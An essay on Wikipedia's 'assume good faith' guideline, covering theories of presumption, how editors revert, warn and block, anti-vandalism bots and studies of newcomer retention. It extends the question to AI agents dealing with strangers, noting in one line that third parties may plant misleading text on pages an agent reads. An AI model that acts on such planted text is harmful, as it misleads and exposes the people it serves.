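# Presuming good faith: Wikipedia's rule for strangers and its extension to AI agents

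## What is a presumption of good faith, and why ask about AI agents?

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit, has a rule for its contributors called "assume good faith". Editors should assume that other people are trying to help the encyclopedia unless there is clear evidence that they are not. The rule matters most between strangers, because volunteer editors spend much of their time responding to accounts they know nothing about. AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, now deal with strangers too when they interact with other people's programs.

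Suppose an account with no earlier edits changes the population in an article on a small town from 48,200 to 42,800, without giving a source or an explanation. A regular editor who watches the article sees the change a few minutes later but can't tell why the newcomer made it. The newcomer may have the latest census open, or may have noticed that someone had swapped two digits. They may have confused the town with the district around it. They may be a teenager testing whether the edit button works, or a vandal who expects a slightly wrong number to last longer than an obscenity.

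She has to respond before she knows which it was. She can restore the old figure, look for a census, write to the account, warn it off as a vandal, or leave the number alone, which is also a response because readers will see it. Wikipedia's assume good faith guideline covers only how she treats the person. Under it, she should not attribute the change to malice without specific evidence. Goldman points out in *Assuming Good Faith Online* that this should be unremarkable, because most people act in good faith most of the time, but that it feels remarkable given what everyone has seen of behaviour on the internet.

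### Acting before the evidence is in

A presumption is a rule for what to take as true, and act on, until the evidence settles the matter. "On Presumption", a 1983 article by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, has become a reference for people who study presumption. She took her model from the law, where she found the term used more precisely than in ordinary speech (Matida 2016, *El derecho como punto de partida al concepto filosófico de presunción*). Courts also cannot leave every question open. When someone has been missing for seven years and nobody knows whether he is alive, a common-law court still has to settle his estate, so it proceeds as if he were dead.

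The rule links two facts. One is a triggering fact, P (the man has been missing for seven years), and the other is a presumed fact, Q (he is dead). Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, set out the reasoning in three lines:

1. Pres(P, Q): P raises the presumption that Q.
2. P is the case.
3. Therefore, Pres Q: presumably, Q.

The third line is weaker than "therefore, Q". It only allows the court to proceed as though the man were dead, although nobody has shown that he is. Ullmann-Margalit describes such rules as "concerned not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them".

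So a person can presume something without believing it. Matida stresses that the rule entitles people to hold Q as true for the decision in front of them, but neither requires nor entitles them to believe it. Duff (2013), in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, draws a similar line for how citizens treat one another. A man who privately thinks his neighbour is a thief and stops inviting him to dinner does not breach the presumptions of innocence that concern Duff, but he would if he painted an accusation on the neighbour's house. On this reading, Wikipedia's phrase is less demanding than it sounds. The editor may suspect the newcomer as much as she likes, provided that she does not treat him as a vandal on suspicion alone.

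Presumptions of this kind are for people who must decide with incomplete or conflicting information. Godden and Walton note that someone who doesn't have to decide can reserve judgement. A passing reader who notices the new population figure doesn't need to presume anything about the person who added it.

A presumption also puts the burden of proof, the duty to give reasons, on whoever rejects the presumed fact. A newcomer to Wikipedia therefore does not have to show that he means well. An editor who accuses him of meaning harm has to show why, usually by pointing to a "diff", a page that shows what an edit changed.

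None of this yet explains why people should presume good faith rather than bad. Uncertainty can't be the reason, because it supports neither presumption over the other. Bodlović (2020), in *On the Differences Between Practical and Cognitive Presumptions*, gives the example of Anne, who is about to leave home when the forecast puts the chance of rain at 50 percent. She acts as if it will rain and takes an umbrella, because wrongly assuming it will stay dry would be the worse mistake. She would rather carry an umbrella for nothing than get soaked and fall ill.

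Ullmann-Margalit gave this consideration the most weight, according to Matida, but she recognised two others. One is probability, since people missing for seven years usually are dead. The other is procedure, because some starting points get an inquiry moving better than others. Her example is a passenger hurt on a railway. The court presumes that the company was negligent, mainly because this is a useful starting point for arguing about the facts.

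Comparing which of two mistakes would be worse can be enough to justify a presumption. Criminal courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one, and the presumption would stand even if most defendants were guilty.

It is less clear that Wikipedia's default could pass the same test. The default is justified partly because an editor who is too generous may leave a wrong number standing a little longer, while one who is too harsh may drive away somebody who would have written good articles for years. But the guideline also rests on the claim that most people try to help the project, and that Wikipedia would have been doomed from the beginning if they did not. Even if that is true of the people who edit an encyclopedia, it may not be true of another group.

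### What ends a presumption

A presumption is rebuttable if enough contrary evidence can defeat it. *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation, And Presumption Of Constitutionality* (2006) explains that lawyers in the Roman tradition also recognise presumptions that no evidence can defeat. The paper quotes the "rebuttal clause" of Ullmann-Margalit's rule, which makes a presumption rebuttable: people should proceed as if Q were true unless or until they have sufficient reason to believe that it is not. Wikipedia's presumption of good faith is rebuttable, so editors need not keep presuming good faith when they see obvious vandalism.

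Only information that bears on the presumed fact can rebut a presumption, and a stronger presumption takes more of it to rebut. If the editor later opens the account's history and finds that it has swapped two digits in the populations of six other towns, that counts as evidence against good faith. Her irritation does not, nor does the newcomer's lack of a user page.

Godden and Walton argue that rebutting a presumption does not automatically establish the opposite claim. The question returns to an ordinary weighing of evidence, with neither side favored at the outset. Duff finds a similar halfway stage in criminal justice. Before a trial, prosecutors need enough evidence to make a case worth answering. That evidence justifies putting a citizen on trial, but not treating him as guilty. The state could not defend trying him if it still treated him simply as innocent. An editor who has found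 two odd changes from one account is in roughly this position. She has reason to check the account's other edits, but not yet to call anyone a vandal.

Rebutting a presumption in one case also differs from giving it up altogether, which Ullmann-Margalit (2000), in a passage reprinted as *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability*, calls revision. People may change, reverse or drop a general rule after concluding that it was a poor idea, has outlived its usefulness or no longer fits the circumstances. Six doctored town populations rebut the presumption for one account but are no reason to deny it to the next.

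Matida thinks Ullmann-Margalit was wrong to hold that every presumption needs a triggering fact. The 2006 paper on constitutionality takes the stricter view, arguing that "every law is constitutional until a court decides otherwise" is not a real presumption because its only condition is that the law exists. Wikipedia's default is close to this case, since its only condition is that somebody has edited something. Whether it counts as a real presumption probably matters little. Its breadth matters more, because newcomers get the benefit of the doubt without having to do anything but edit.

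A rival theory, from the argumentation scholar Fred Kauffeld, gives less reason to presume good faith of strangers. As Godden and Walton report it, we presume things of people because they have obligations and would rather meet them than face criticism, lost esteem or punishment. Godden and Walton object with the case of a soldier whose duty is to raise the flag at dawn but who regularly oversleeps. We are entitled to expect him to raise it, but it would be foolish to count on it. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but Kauffeld considers what the other party has to lose, which the comparison of errors leaves out. An account that is four minutes old has no esteem to lose, so it has a weak claim to good faith if the presumption depends on what it has at stake. Its claim may still be strong if the presumption depends on which mistake is worse, as long as mistakes are easy to correct.

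### Motives, competence, truth and permission

To presume good faith is to assume that the other party does not intend to harm or deceive. This is narrower than "trust", which in ordinary speech covers several things at once. A parent can be sure that a fourteen-year-old means well and still not hand over the car keys. The presumption is only about motives, and it leaves open whether the other party is competent, whether what they say is true, and what they should be allowed to do.

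The population figure shows how easily good motives, competence and accuracy can occur without one another. The newcomer may have wanted to improve the article but misread the census table, taking the line for the district instead of the line for the town. Or he may be an honest, careful demographer whose number is false because he copied the right line from a table that the census office has since corrected. Someone with a grudge against the article's main author may also go through her work looking for slips and post an accurate figure.

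Permission is also separate from good faith. The account could change the article because Wikipedia's software, which doesn't check motives, let it. If a news story brings many bad edits to the page, an administrator can restrict editing for a week without accusing this newcomer of anything. And an editor whose honesty nobody has questioned still cannot delete the article, because the site lets few people delete articles.

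Wikipedia's guideline makes some of these distinctions itself. Editors who try to help may lack the information or skill to succeed, so criticising their work is compatible with presuming that they mean well. Editors should assume that someone who uploads a picture intends to comply with copyright law and the site's policies, but they need not assume that the person has complied, and the picture may be removed if its paperwork is inadequate. Repeated policy violations bring sanctions whether or not the editor acted in bad faith.

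Our editor can therefore restore the old number, thank the newcomer for his interest and ask where the new one came from. She has presumed that his motives are good, but she hasn't accepted his figure or assumed that he is skilled at reading tables, and his permissions haven't changed. The default is bearable largely because it commits her to so little.

### When the stranger is a program

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The program gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment account. The model chooses a step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it. An agent can send an email or pay a bill itself, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions leaves the reader to act on the answer.

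A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or work and so affect one another's results. One company may run all of them, with one agent writing software and another testing it. The company has then chosen the agents and can inspect them all. When the agents belong to different owners, there may be nobody who chose them all or can inspect them all.

Suppose a household's boiler breaks down in January. The owner tells her agent to get it repaired, and it writes to a heating firm, whose own agent answers. The two agents have never exchanged a message, and neither they nor their owners know anything about each other's past conduct. The firm's agent offers Thursday morning and asks for the address, a photograph of the boiler and an £80 deposit. The household's agent has to reply, though it knows roughly as little about the firm as the editor knew about whoever changed her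 number.

The same four matters come up. The household's agent might presume that the firm is not out to cheat anyone. That would not mean accepting that the firm's agent has read the repairman's calendar correctly, or that the spare part costs what the message says. Nor would it settle whether to send the money, let alone the front door code. The firm's agent faces a smaller version of the problem, since it must decide whether to keep Thursday free for a customer who may not exist.

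It is harder to say whose good faith is in question with an AI agent than with a Wikipedia editor. An agent may faithfully carry out a dishonest owner's instructions. An honest owner's agent may pass on a falsehood because its model made an error, or because a third party planted misleading text on a page it read. Philosophers disagree about whether a program has motives of its own. Ullmann-Margalit's account does not require settling that dispute, because it treats presuming as a way of acting, which does not require a belief about anyone's inner life. Presuming good faith of an agent can mean dealing with it as though neither the agent nor whoever directs it were trying to harm or deceive.

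If the firm's agent asked for the owner's bank password, that would rebut the presumption for this one exchange. Whether agents should start with such a presumption at all is a question about the general rule, and so about what Ullmann-Margalit calls revision. Wikipedia's volunteers adopted theirs for people editing pages where an editor can restore yesterday's number in seconds, whereas getting £80 back may take longer. Which parts of their default carry over to a meeting between two agents with different owners and no shared history: the presumption about motives, the burden on the accuser, or the readiness to let a stranger act before anyone has checked?

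## How does Wikipedia apply the presumption, from first edit to block?

Wikipedia let strangers edit its articles unchecked from the time it opened in January 2001. The "Assume good faith" page dates from March 2004, and the rule grew out of quarrels between people who were already editing.

The readiness to presume good faith came with the software. A wiki is a website whose readers can edit its pages, and the programmer Ward Cunningham started the first one in 1995 to collect advice on software design. Wikipedia keeps nearly every earlier version of an article, so anyone can restore what someone else has spoiled. In *Good Faith Collaboration* (2010), an ethnography of Wikipedia's editors, Joseph Reagle connects this to how they treat each other, since contributors can be bold and others can stay calm about it when changes are easy to reverse.

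Reagle thinks the rule most likely goes back to an October 2002 essay, "Staying cool when the editing gets hot", which advised editors who were losing their tempers to ignore insults, take a breather and "assume the best about people". The advice moved to an etiquette page in January 2004, and that August a link to the new "Assume good faith" page replaced it.

MeatballWiki, where people who ran wikis compared notes, also had a page on assuming good faith. Its contributors gave another reason for doing so, which is that assumptions about people can come true. They assumed good faith partly to create it, and warned that assuming stupidity or indifference would encourage those too. Reagle adds a reason from psychology. People tend to blame other people's failures on character and their own on circumstances, so an editor who trusts her first impression will probably see more malice than there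 is. He cites Catherine Cramton's study of people working together by email, in which members of the successful groups gave one another the benefit of the doubt. The study is weaker support than it looks, because people may find it easier to be generous when their work is going well.

Wikipedia's rules come in three ranks. An essay gives the opinions of one or more editors, a guideline has general agreement but allows exceptions, and a policy is more official and allows fewer. Editors demoted "Assume good faith" from policy to guideline in 2006 because they could rarely act on a rule about what people assume. Civility stayed a policy because anyone can judge whether what an editor wrote was rude.

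Wikipedians call the rule fundamental but decline to enforce it directly. In June 2017 an editor again proposed making it a policy. The talk page archive *Assume good faith/Archive 9* records two supporters, including the proposer, and nearly twenty opponents. Most opponents thought nobody could enforce such a policy, because an administrator would have to read an editor's mind to know whether he had assumed good faith. Several also complained that editors already used the rule as a weapon against their critics.

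### What editors presume, and what counts against it

In the April 2024 wording of Wikipedia's assume good faith guideline, assuming good faith means assuming that other people intend no harm to Wikipedia, even if their edits cause some. This is slightly less than assuming that they are trying to help. A musician who writes an article about himself may not intend to harm or help Wikipedia. In January 2020 an editor complained on the talk page about musicians and estate agents who promoted themselves and then pleaded ignorance of the rules. He argued that everybody knew by then that Wikipedia had rules, so editors should stop extending good faith to all newcomers. His complaint was mostly about self-interest, which the guideline's contrast between helping and harming does not quite cover.

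By July 2024, editors had removed a sentence from Wikipedia's guideline on assuming good faith that said the project would be doomed if most people did not try to help it. They kept the claim that most people try to help. The removed sentence was a poor argument, because a site can survive a great many hostile edits if undoing one takes less effort than making it.

The guideline's standard example of evidence against good faith is obvious vandalism. This is somewhat circular, because Wikipedia's policy defines vandalism as editing deliberately intended to obstruct the project's purpose, so an editor who calls an edit vandalism has already reached a conclusion about motive. All she can see is an edit with hardly any innocent explanation. The proposer of 2017 gave the example of somebody replacing the picture of Donald Trump in his article with a picture of Hitler, which nobody would do by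 mistake. Two swapped digits in a town's population have plenty of innocent explanations, which become implausible only after the same thing happens to several towns.

This is why editors who doubt someone's conduct have to produce diffs. A diff shows the change, the account that made it and the time, and anyone can open it, so the case doesn't depend on the accuser's word. If an editor keeps alleging bad faith without such evidence, others may treat the allegations as a personal attack. Administrators, the volunteers who can block accounts and delete pages, are under the same restriction when they deal with a possible breach of policy.

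In March 2026, editors banned most AI-written text from articles and applied similar reasoning to suspected AI use. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the new rule's caution that some people write rather like language models, so style alone does not justify sanctions. An editor who suspects AI use should check whether the text complies with the content policies and look at the person's recent edits.

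Even when bad faith seems likely, the guideline recommends discussing what someone did, not their motives. Accusations about motive cause resentment, and the accused can't disprove them. They are also usually unnecessary, since editors have to remove a wrong number whatever its author intended.

Reagle's example is a quarrel from April 2005 on the discussion page for the article on evolution. A contributor called Salva31, whose changes had been rejected, accused the others of lacking a spirit of cooperation. One of them replied with a list of things Salva31 had done, including writing in an insulting tone and posting too much. The same editor also attributed a motive to him, saying he was trying to intimidate people. Another editor then admitted to having been uncivil to Salva31, who thanked him and apologised for helping to escalate the quarrel. The list gave Salva31 specific conduct to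 apologise for, and an apology would have been harder if somebody had opened by calling him a troll.

Talking about good faith can cause offence. Some editors label a revert (the undoing of an edit) with the words "good faith edit". In 2019 one editor objected on the talk page that the label made him feel worse, because it implied that someone had considered whether he was a vandal. Another, who removed a lot of vandalism, said he meant it as a compliment and wanted onlookers to be able to tell such edits from vandalism. Editors joke about "Carbonite's law", which holds that the more a user invokes "assume good faith" in his own defence, the less likely he is to be acting in good faith. The guideline also says that telling people to assume good faith can be a way of accusing them of not doing so.

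The Wikipedia essay *Be the glue* treats the presumption as a way for editors to find out by trying whether they have common ground with someone. On this view, editors should deal with the other person earnestly, as though he meant well, but they needn't police their own thoughts. The editor in the population case does this when she asks the newcomer where his figure came from. If he is a demographer, he will probably tell her. If he doesn't reply and changes another town's figure, she has learned something, although silence alone is weak evidence because many newcomers don't know that anyone has written to them.

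### What good intentions do not settle

Under Wikipedia's policy on verifiability, whoever adds or restores disputed material must supply a reliable source that supports it. The newcomer therefore has to support his number with a source such as a census, but he doesn't have to prove that he means well. If the other editor alleges malice, she has to prove it.

Editors confuse the two often enough that they have debated adding a warning to the guideline. In 2016 one editor reported that people in deletion debates commonly cited a paywalled source and said good faith required everyone to accept that it showed the subject was notable, Wikipedia's word for important enough to have an article. A supporter of the warning said he had come across fake references hundreds of times. Most of the others voted the proposal down, although several agreed that the argument was illegitimate. They thought the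 rules already dealt with it, because anyone who doubts a source can ask for a quotation.

By July 2024, Wikipedia had added a broader warning to the rule. It says that "presume good intent" is a closer paraphrase, and that the rule doesn't mean assuming another editor has checked the facts. An editor may not rely on good faith to vouch for the contents of a book she can't obtain, or to assume that a colleague looked for sources before removing an unsourced paragraph. The warning also covers bad actors who cite the rule as if others had to keep trusting them whatever they did.

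A badly documented image may still be deleted even if the uploader meant well, and good intentions do not excuse repeated breaches of policy. The guideline accepts that people may even engage in sockpuppetry, the deceptive use of several accounts, in good faith. Wikipedia's policy is to block people to prevent further damage, never to punish them. This helps explain why an administrator can leave the question of motive open but needs to know whether the trouble will continue.

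Some well-meaning editors keep causing trouble, and the essay "Competence is required" is about them. It argues that good intentions cannot replace abilities such as reading and writing English well enough, judging a source, talking to other editors and noticing when a task is beyond one's skill. An editor who lacks these abilities and does not improve after patient explanation may be restricted or blocked, even if everyone agrees that they were trying to help. Editors often cite the essay in disputes, though it cautions against using it to call people incompetent.

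The newest limit on the presumption concerns text that people have generated with AI. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, as worded in June 2026, applies once editors have determined that someone has a history of AI use. It allows other editors to presume that a whole series of that person's contributions breaks policy and to revert them without reviewing each one. The person must be blocked or nearly inactive, and the edits must match the timing and pattern of ones that editors have already judged very likely to be AI-generated. If such a person is the only significant author of an article, an editor can nominate it for deletion. The article is deleted after five days if nobody objects and an administrator finds that the conditions are met.

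This rule is a presumption in Ullmann-Margalit's full sense, with a triggering fact and a way of rebutting it, but it works against the contributor. Anyone may restore the text after checking every source and taking responsibility for the result. The rule doesn't require a finding of malice. It makes sense when the possible mistakes are compared, because a program can produce in a minute what takes a volunteer an evening to check, and a good paragraph removed by mistake can always be restored. Editors already had a similar procedure for people who had repeatedly copied other writers' work.

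### One bad edit, from the log to the appeal

Suppose the newcomer who changed 48,200 to 42,800 is a vandal working his way through the towns of one county. Before saving his edit, the software checks it against filters that experienced editors have written. These can stop an obscenity or a new account blanking a page, but they let his two swapped digits through.

The new figure goes live at once, without anyone approving it. The edit also appears in public records, including the site-wide log of recent changes, the article's history and the account's list of contributions. The presumption is riskiest at this stage, because Wikipedia lets the editor act as well as assuming he means well.

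Volunteers called patrollers then read the log of recent changes, usually with software that puts suspicious edits at the top. Bots, which are programs that edit without a person approving each change, also read it. In this case both miss a plausible number in a dull article, but the editor who follows the page finds it a few minutes later.

She reverts it. A Wikipedia help discussion from May 2025 describes the three buttons she can choose from if she uses Twinkle, a popular add-on for patrollers. All three remove the number and differ only in what she tells the newcomer about himself. "Rollback (AGF)" opens a box for her explanation, already labelled as assuming good faith. The plain "rollback" button opens an empty box. The "vandalism" button opens the newcomer's discussion page so that she can warn him, and gives her no room to explain the revert. For a first edit like this one, she ought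 to choose one of the first two.

Wikipedia forbids an editor to revert the same page more than three times in 24 hours, with an exception for obvious vandalism. An editor who treats an honest disagreement as vandalism and keeps reverting may therefore be blocked herself.

Then come the warnings, which are ready-made messages in four grades. Wikipedia's WikiProject User warnings, in *Template coding*, describes what each grade assumes:

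| Grade | What it assumes about motive | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No malice | A welcome and a polite pointer to help pages or a practice page |
| 2 | Nothing either way | A polite request to stop, with a mention of consequences |
| 3 | Bad faith | A stern order to stop |
| 4 | Bad faith | A sterner order to stop |

The second grade of warning matches the halfway stage that Godden and Walton describe, in which the presumption has lapsed but nobody has established the opposite. At the third, the patroller treats the presumption as rebutted. The grades need not come in order, because the evidence rebuts the presumption and the grade only reflects how one patroller read that evidence. Someone who replaces a president's portrait with Hitler's may get a stern message first, since that edit is enough evidence by itself.

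In this case the editor sends the vandal a friendly message about the first town and a neutral one about the second. She then opens the list of his contributions and finds the same kind of change in four more articles, each time without a source and contradicting the census. Together, the six edits have no likely innocent explanation, so she stops presuming good faith and sends a last warning. He then changes a seventh town's article.

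A weakness of this ladder is that a mistaken first warning makes a second more likely. A patroller often chooses the grade alone and in seconds, and the next patroller sees the choice. Reagle noted in 2010 that patrolling software already ranked edits as more suspicious when the editor had earlier warnings. Newcomers bear most of the risk because they have no record to set against the mistake.

The editor reports the account on a page called "Administrator intervention against vandalism", which is for obvious and persistent cases. Less clear cases go to a general noticeboard, where editors may argue for days. An administrator who answers the report is supposed to look at the edits herself and check that the account continued after fair warning. This means the newcomer is also judged by someone who hasn't had to repair his edits.

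The administrator then blocks the account, so the software no longer accepts its edits. The block usually has no end date if the account has only vandalised. A block for vandalism confirms that the presumption of good faith has been rebutted, but a block for endless reverting or incompetence does not, because honest people do these things too. The guideline requires civility even towards a proven vandal, partly because outsiders can settle a dispute more easily when one side has behaved well throughout.

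Blocked people can normally still write on their own discussion page, where they can appeal, and a different administrator decides the appeal. The burden of proof is now on the blocked person. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, advised people hoping to return that good faith and a wish to help build the encyclopedia are usually not enough, and that they have to persuade others that something has changed. It helps to promise not to repeat the conduct that led to the block, and to have worked on a similar project in the meantime or matured, as many teenagers quickly do.

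A blocked vandal can start over by opening another account. Wikipedia's software makes this slightly harder, since a block can also stop new accounts from the same internet address for a day or so. After that, he can return under another name and get the same full presumption of good faith as any stranger.

### Programs that look for damage

Volunteers have run ClueBot NG, the best-known of the patrolling bots, on the English Wikipedia since 2010. Unlike the people whose edits it checks, it needed approval before it could edit. It measures features of each new edit, such as the words added and the share of capital letters, and feeds them to a neural network that scores the edit. Its makers trained the network on edits that people had labeled as vandalism or not. If the score is above a threshold, the bot reverts the edit, often within seconds, and leaves a warning.

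The choice of threshold depends on whether it is worse to miss vandalism or to revert a good edit. According to the operators' documentation, the bot catches about 40 percent of vandalism when they set the threshold to wrongly revert at most 0.1 percent of good edits. At an earlier setting of 0.25 percent, it caught about 55 percent.

On a hypothetical day with 100,000 edits, 5,000 of them vandalism, the stricter setting would catch 2,000 of the bad edits and wrongly revert up to 95 of the 95,000 good ones, or about one mistake for every 21 catches. The looser setting would catch 750 more but make roughly 140 more mistakes, or about one for every five extra catches. The operators chose the stricter setting, which leaves more vandalism to human patrollers, and so gave contributors the benefit of the doubt. The bot also normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day, so someone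 reverted by mistake can put the edit back.

ClueBot NG sorts edits into vandalism and everything else, with no separate category for damaging edits made in good faith. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, introduced ORES, a scoring service that rates damage and good faith separately. Its developers asked volunteers whether each edit in a sample damaged the article and whether its author seemed to be acting in good faith, then trained a separate model on each set of answers. *ORES*, a 2020 paper by Aaron Halfaker and Stuart Geiger, describes how patrollers can use the two models together to find edits that are probably damaging but probably well meant, and offer help to the people who made them.

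The volunteers could not see intentions, so the model behind the good-faith score learned which edits look well meant to experienced Wikipedians. A tidy change of two digits looks harmless on both scores. A newer family of Wikimedia models gives only one score, the risk that other editors will revert an edit, so it doesn't distinguish a bad edit from a bad motive. This may be good enough for finding damage, but it is less help in deciding what to write to the person who caused it.

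Other Wikipedia rules apply regardless of an editor's motive. An administrator who expects trouble on a page can protect it. The mildest form, called semi-protection, allows only accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits to change the page. A stricter form requires 30 days and 500 edits, and the strictest allows only administrators to edit. These thresholds shut out honest newcomers along with vandals. A patient vandal can meet the lower ones, but must spend time and make edits to qualify each new account.

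Administrators apply a gentler restriction, called pending changes, to relatively few articles. Anyone can still edit these articles, but most readers don't see a change by a new or unregistered editor until an experienced editor accepts it. Wikipedia still presumes that these editors mean well, but it checks their changes before publishing them rather than afterwards.

### How long damage lasts

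In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG broke down four times, for days to weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker's 2013 paper *When the Levee Breaks* treated the breakdowns as a natural experiment, comparing how quickly editors reverted bad edits with and without the bot. Reverts took almost twice as long while it was down, though people and other programs eventually removed the damage it would have caught. The breakdowns were not randomly timed, but there is no obvious reason why vandals would have behaved differently during them. The result suggests that Wikipedia could keep presuming good faith with human labour alone, but readers would see more vandalism before it was removed.

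The bot mostly catches obvious damage. In a 2016 paper, *Disinformation on the Web*, Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec studied a less obvious kind, whole articles about invented people, things or events. They collected more than 20,000 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and measured how long each had lasted. Editors flagged about nine in ten within an hour. About one in a hundred survived for more than a year, and a few of the survivors picked up readers and links from elsewhere on the web. The sample includes only hoaxes that somebody eventually noticed, so the true share of long survivors must be higher, but nobody can calculate how much higher from these data.

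The three researchers also showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked which was the hoax. People chose correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A program chose correctly 86 percent of the time, using clues such as how other articles linked to the page and its creator's record. People who judged by reading the article had less evidence, because the better hoaxes were carefully written.

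Both studies use data from years when a convincing fake article still took a person some effort to write, and neither gives a detection time for Wikipedia in 2026. A more recent figure covers only one small part of the system. At 12:30 on 28 June 2025, a bot's count on Wikipedia's *Template index/User namespace* showed one page with changes awaiting review. Reviewers were evidently keeping up that day with the edits the software had queued for them. A swapped digit in an unprotected article does not enter this queue, and it stays until someone who knows the town or has the census open happens to look.

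## What is lost when newcomers are treated as suspects?

When an editor suspects an honest newcomer, the newcomer may leave for good, and nothing records the articles he would have written. Researchers have to estimate this loss by comparing newcomers who were rejected with those who were not.

The size of the risk depends on how many newcomers mean well. For *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues drew 100 newly registered editors at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers read each newcomer's first editing session, without seeing the date, and sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people trying but failing to be useful, and people making valuable contributions. The share in the two well-meaning groups fell from 92.2 percent in early 2005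 to 79.8 percent in early 2006, then held fairly steady.

So anyone who presumed bad faith of every new account would have been wrong roughly four times in five. The raters often disagreed about which of the four groups a newcomer belonged in, but 93.6 percent of their ratings matched their collective view on whether the newcomer meant well. However, they were inferring motives from edits, and the sample excludes people who edited without an account.

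### What a revert does to a newcomer

In *Don't Bite the Newbies* (2011), Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl took one edit from each of 400,000 registered editors of the English Wikipedia. Other people had reverted half of these edits, and the researchers left out reverts labelled as removing vandalism. They compared each editor's activity in the week before the edit with the four weeks after it.

In the first week, activity rose by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much a person's activity normally varies) among editors whose work survived and fell by about 0.1 among those who had been reverted. After controls for experience and the kind of edit, a revert roughly halved the odds that someone would still be editing eight weeks later. Editors with more than a year's experience recovered within two weeks, but those with less than a month's experience took more than four weeks. Newcomers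 also fared worse when an experienced editor reverted them.

The same study found that reverts did some good. Among editors who stayed, the chance that a later edit would be reverted fell by about four percentage points, from around 11 percent. They also made smaller changes, so some of the improvement may just be caution. To weigh the losses against the gains, the researchers multiplied the number of words each editor added by the number of later versions in which those words survived. Reverted editors improved more on this measure than the others, even counting those who quit. The researchers concluded that reverting was healthy overall, though it harmed newcomers.

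That conclusion depends on a four-week count. If a newcomer who would have written articles for ten years leaves, the count includes only four weeks of the lost work. Reverts are also not random. A reverted editor may have been having a bad week and would have done better the next week anyway, or may have had little interest in Wikipedia's rules and would have left regardless.

An editor can revert a change without accusing anyone of vandalism, as the choice of buttons in Twinkle shows, and the 2011 data can't separate the disappointment of losing an edit from the insult of being taken for a vandal. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues, 2012) comes closer, with an experiment that varied the warning messages newcomers received after somebody rejected their work. Messages in which a named Wikipedian took personal responsibility for the decision were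 much more successful than the standard ones, although the best wording depended on why the newcomer had joined. All of these newcomers had lost their edits, so the difference came from the messages.

### Did rejection cause the decline in editors?

The number of registered editors making at least five edits a month on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007, then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a change in how Wikipedia treated newcomers. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first sitting rose from 6.1 to 18.2 percent. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent and did not recover.

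Volunteers were adopting faster patrolling tools at the time, which accounted for none of the reverts of well-meaning newcomers in 2006 and about 40 percent in 2010. Editors who used these tools were also less likely to discuss a revert afterwards. When a newcomer asked about a revert on the article's discussion page, editors who had used Huggle, a program for judging edits quickly, replied 7 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those who had used Twinkle. More than 900 newcomers tried to start a discussion with an automated account that had reverted them, but the major bots could not reply.

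Among 1,708 newcomers whom the raters had judged well-meaning, a revert in the first editing session cut the odds of staying by about 40 percent. A revert made with a tool cut the odds much further, but that estimate is so imprecise that the extra reduction could be anything from slight to nearly total.

These early reverts seem to explain only a small part of the drop. If every reverted newcomer had left at once, and would otherwise have been as likely to stay as everyone else, the rise in the reverted share from 6.1 to 18.2 percent would have lowered survival from 25.6 percent to about 22 percent. Survival actually fell to 11.7 percent. Later reverts, deleted articles and seeing other people's quarrels may account for some of the remaining ten points. But in the study's model, each year's newcomers were less likely to stay than the previous year's, even after adjusting for first-day reverts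 and deletions.

There are several other possible explanations. The easy articles may already have been written, or later arrivals may have cared less than the early enthusiasts. Wikipedia's priorities were also changing. Its co-founder Jimmy Wales urged editors in 2006 to put quality ahead of quantity, and after a libel scandal they tightened the rules on biographies of living people. Halfaker and colleagues dispute the idea that the easy work had run out, pointing out that fewer than one article in 200 had reached Wikipedia's "good" standard. That doesn't fully rule it out, because the remaining work could still have been hard. By 2009 newcomers were typically editing articles four times as long as in 2004, and their edits were more likely to be rejected on long articles.

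The stricter filters also protected readers. By mid-2012, ClueBot NG was removing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. When the bot was down during the periods Geiger and Halfaker studied, damage stayed up almost twice as long. *The Rise and Decline* acknowledges that quality would probably have suffered without such tools, but criticizes them for letting patrollers only accept or reject an edit, when a clumsy paragraph from a well-meaning stranger often needed rewriting.

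### Can a warmer welcome keep people?

If a cold reception drives newcomers away, a warm one should keep some of them, which is easier to test. The best-known attempt is the Teahouse, a forum opened in 2012 where experienced editors answer newcomers promptly and politely. Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) describes an experiment with it. On 71 days in the winter of 2014–15, researchers identified accounts less than two days old that had made at least five edits and received no serious warning. A bot invited 11,674 of these newcomers to the Teahouse, while another 3,092, chosen at random, got no invitation.

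The preliminary results slightly favoured the Teahouse. Invited newcomers were over 10 percent more likely than uninvited ones to make an edit three to four weeks later, and over 10 percent more likely to make five edits between two and six months later. (These differences are relative, so if 20 in 100 uninvited newcomers had stayed, a little over 22 in 100 invited ones would have.) These were two of six planned comparisons. Both passed the usual test of statistical significance, but neither would have passed after a standard correction for making six comparisons. Three of the others came close to significance and also favoured the Teahouse. *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018) reported the finished study, for which a second round of data collection had been planned. It found better retention in both the short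 and the long term, among busy newcomers and less busy ones.

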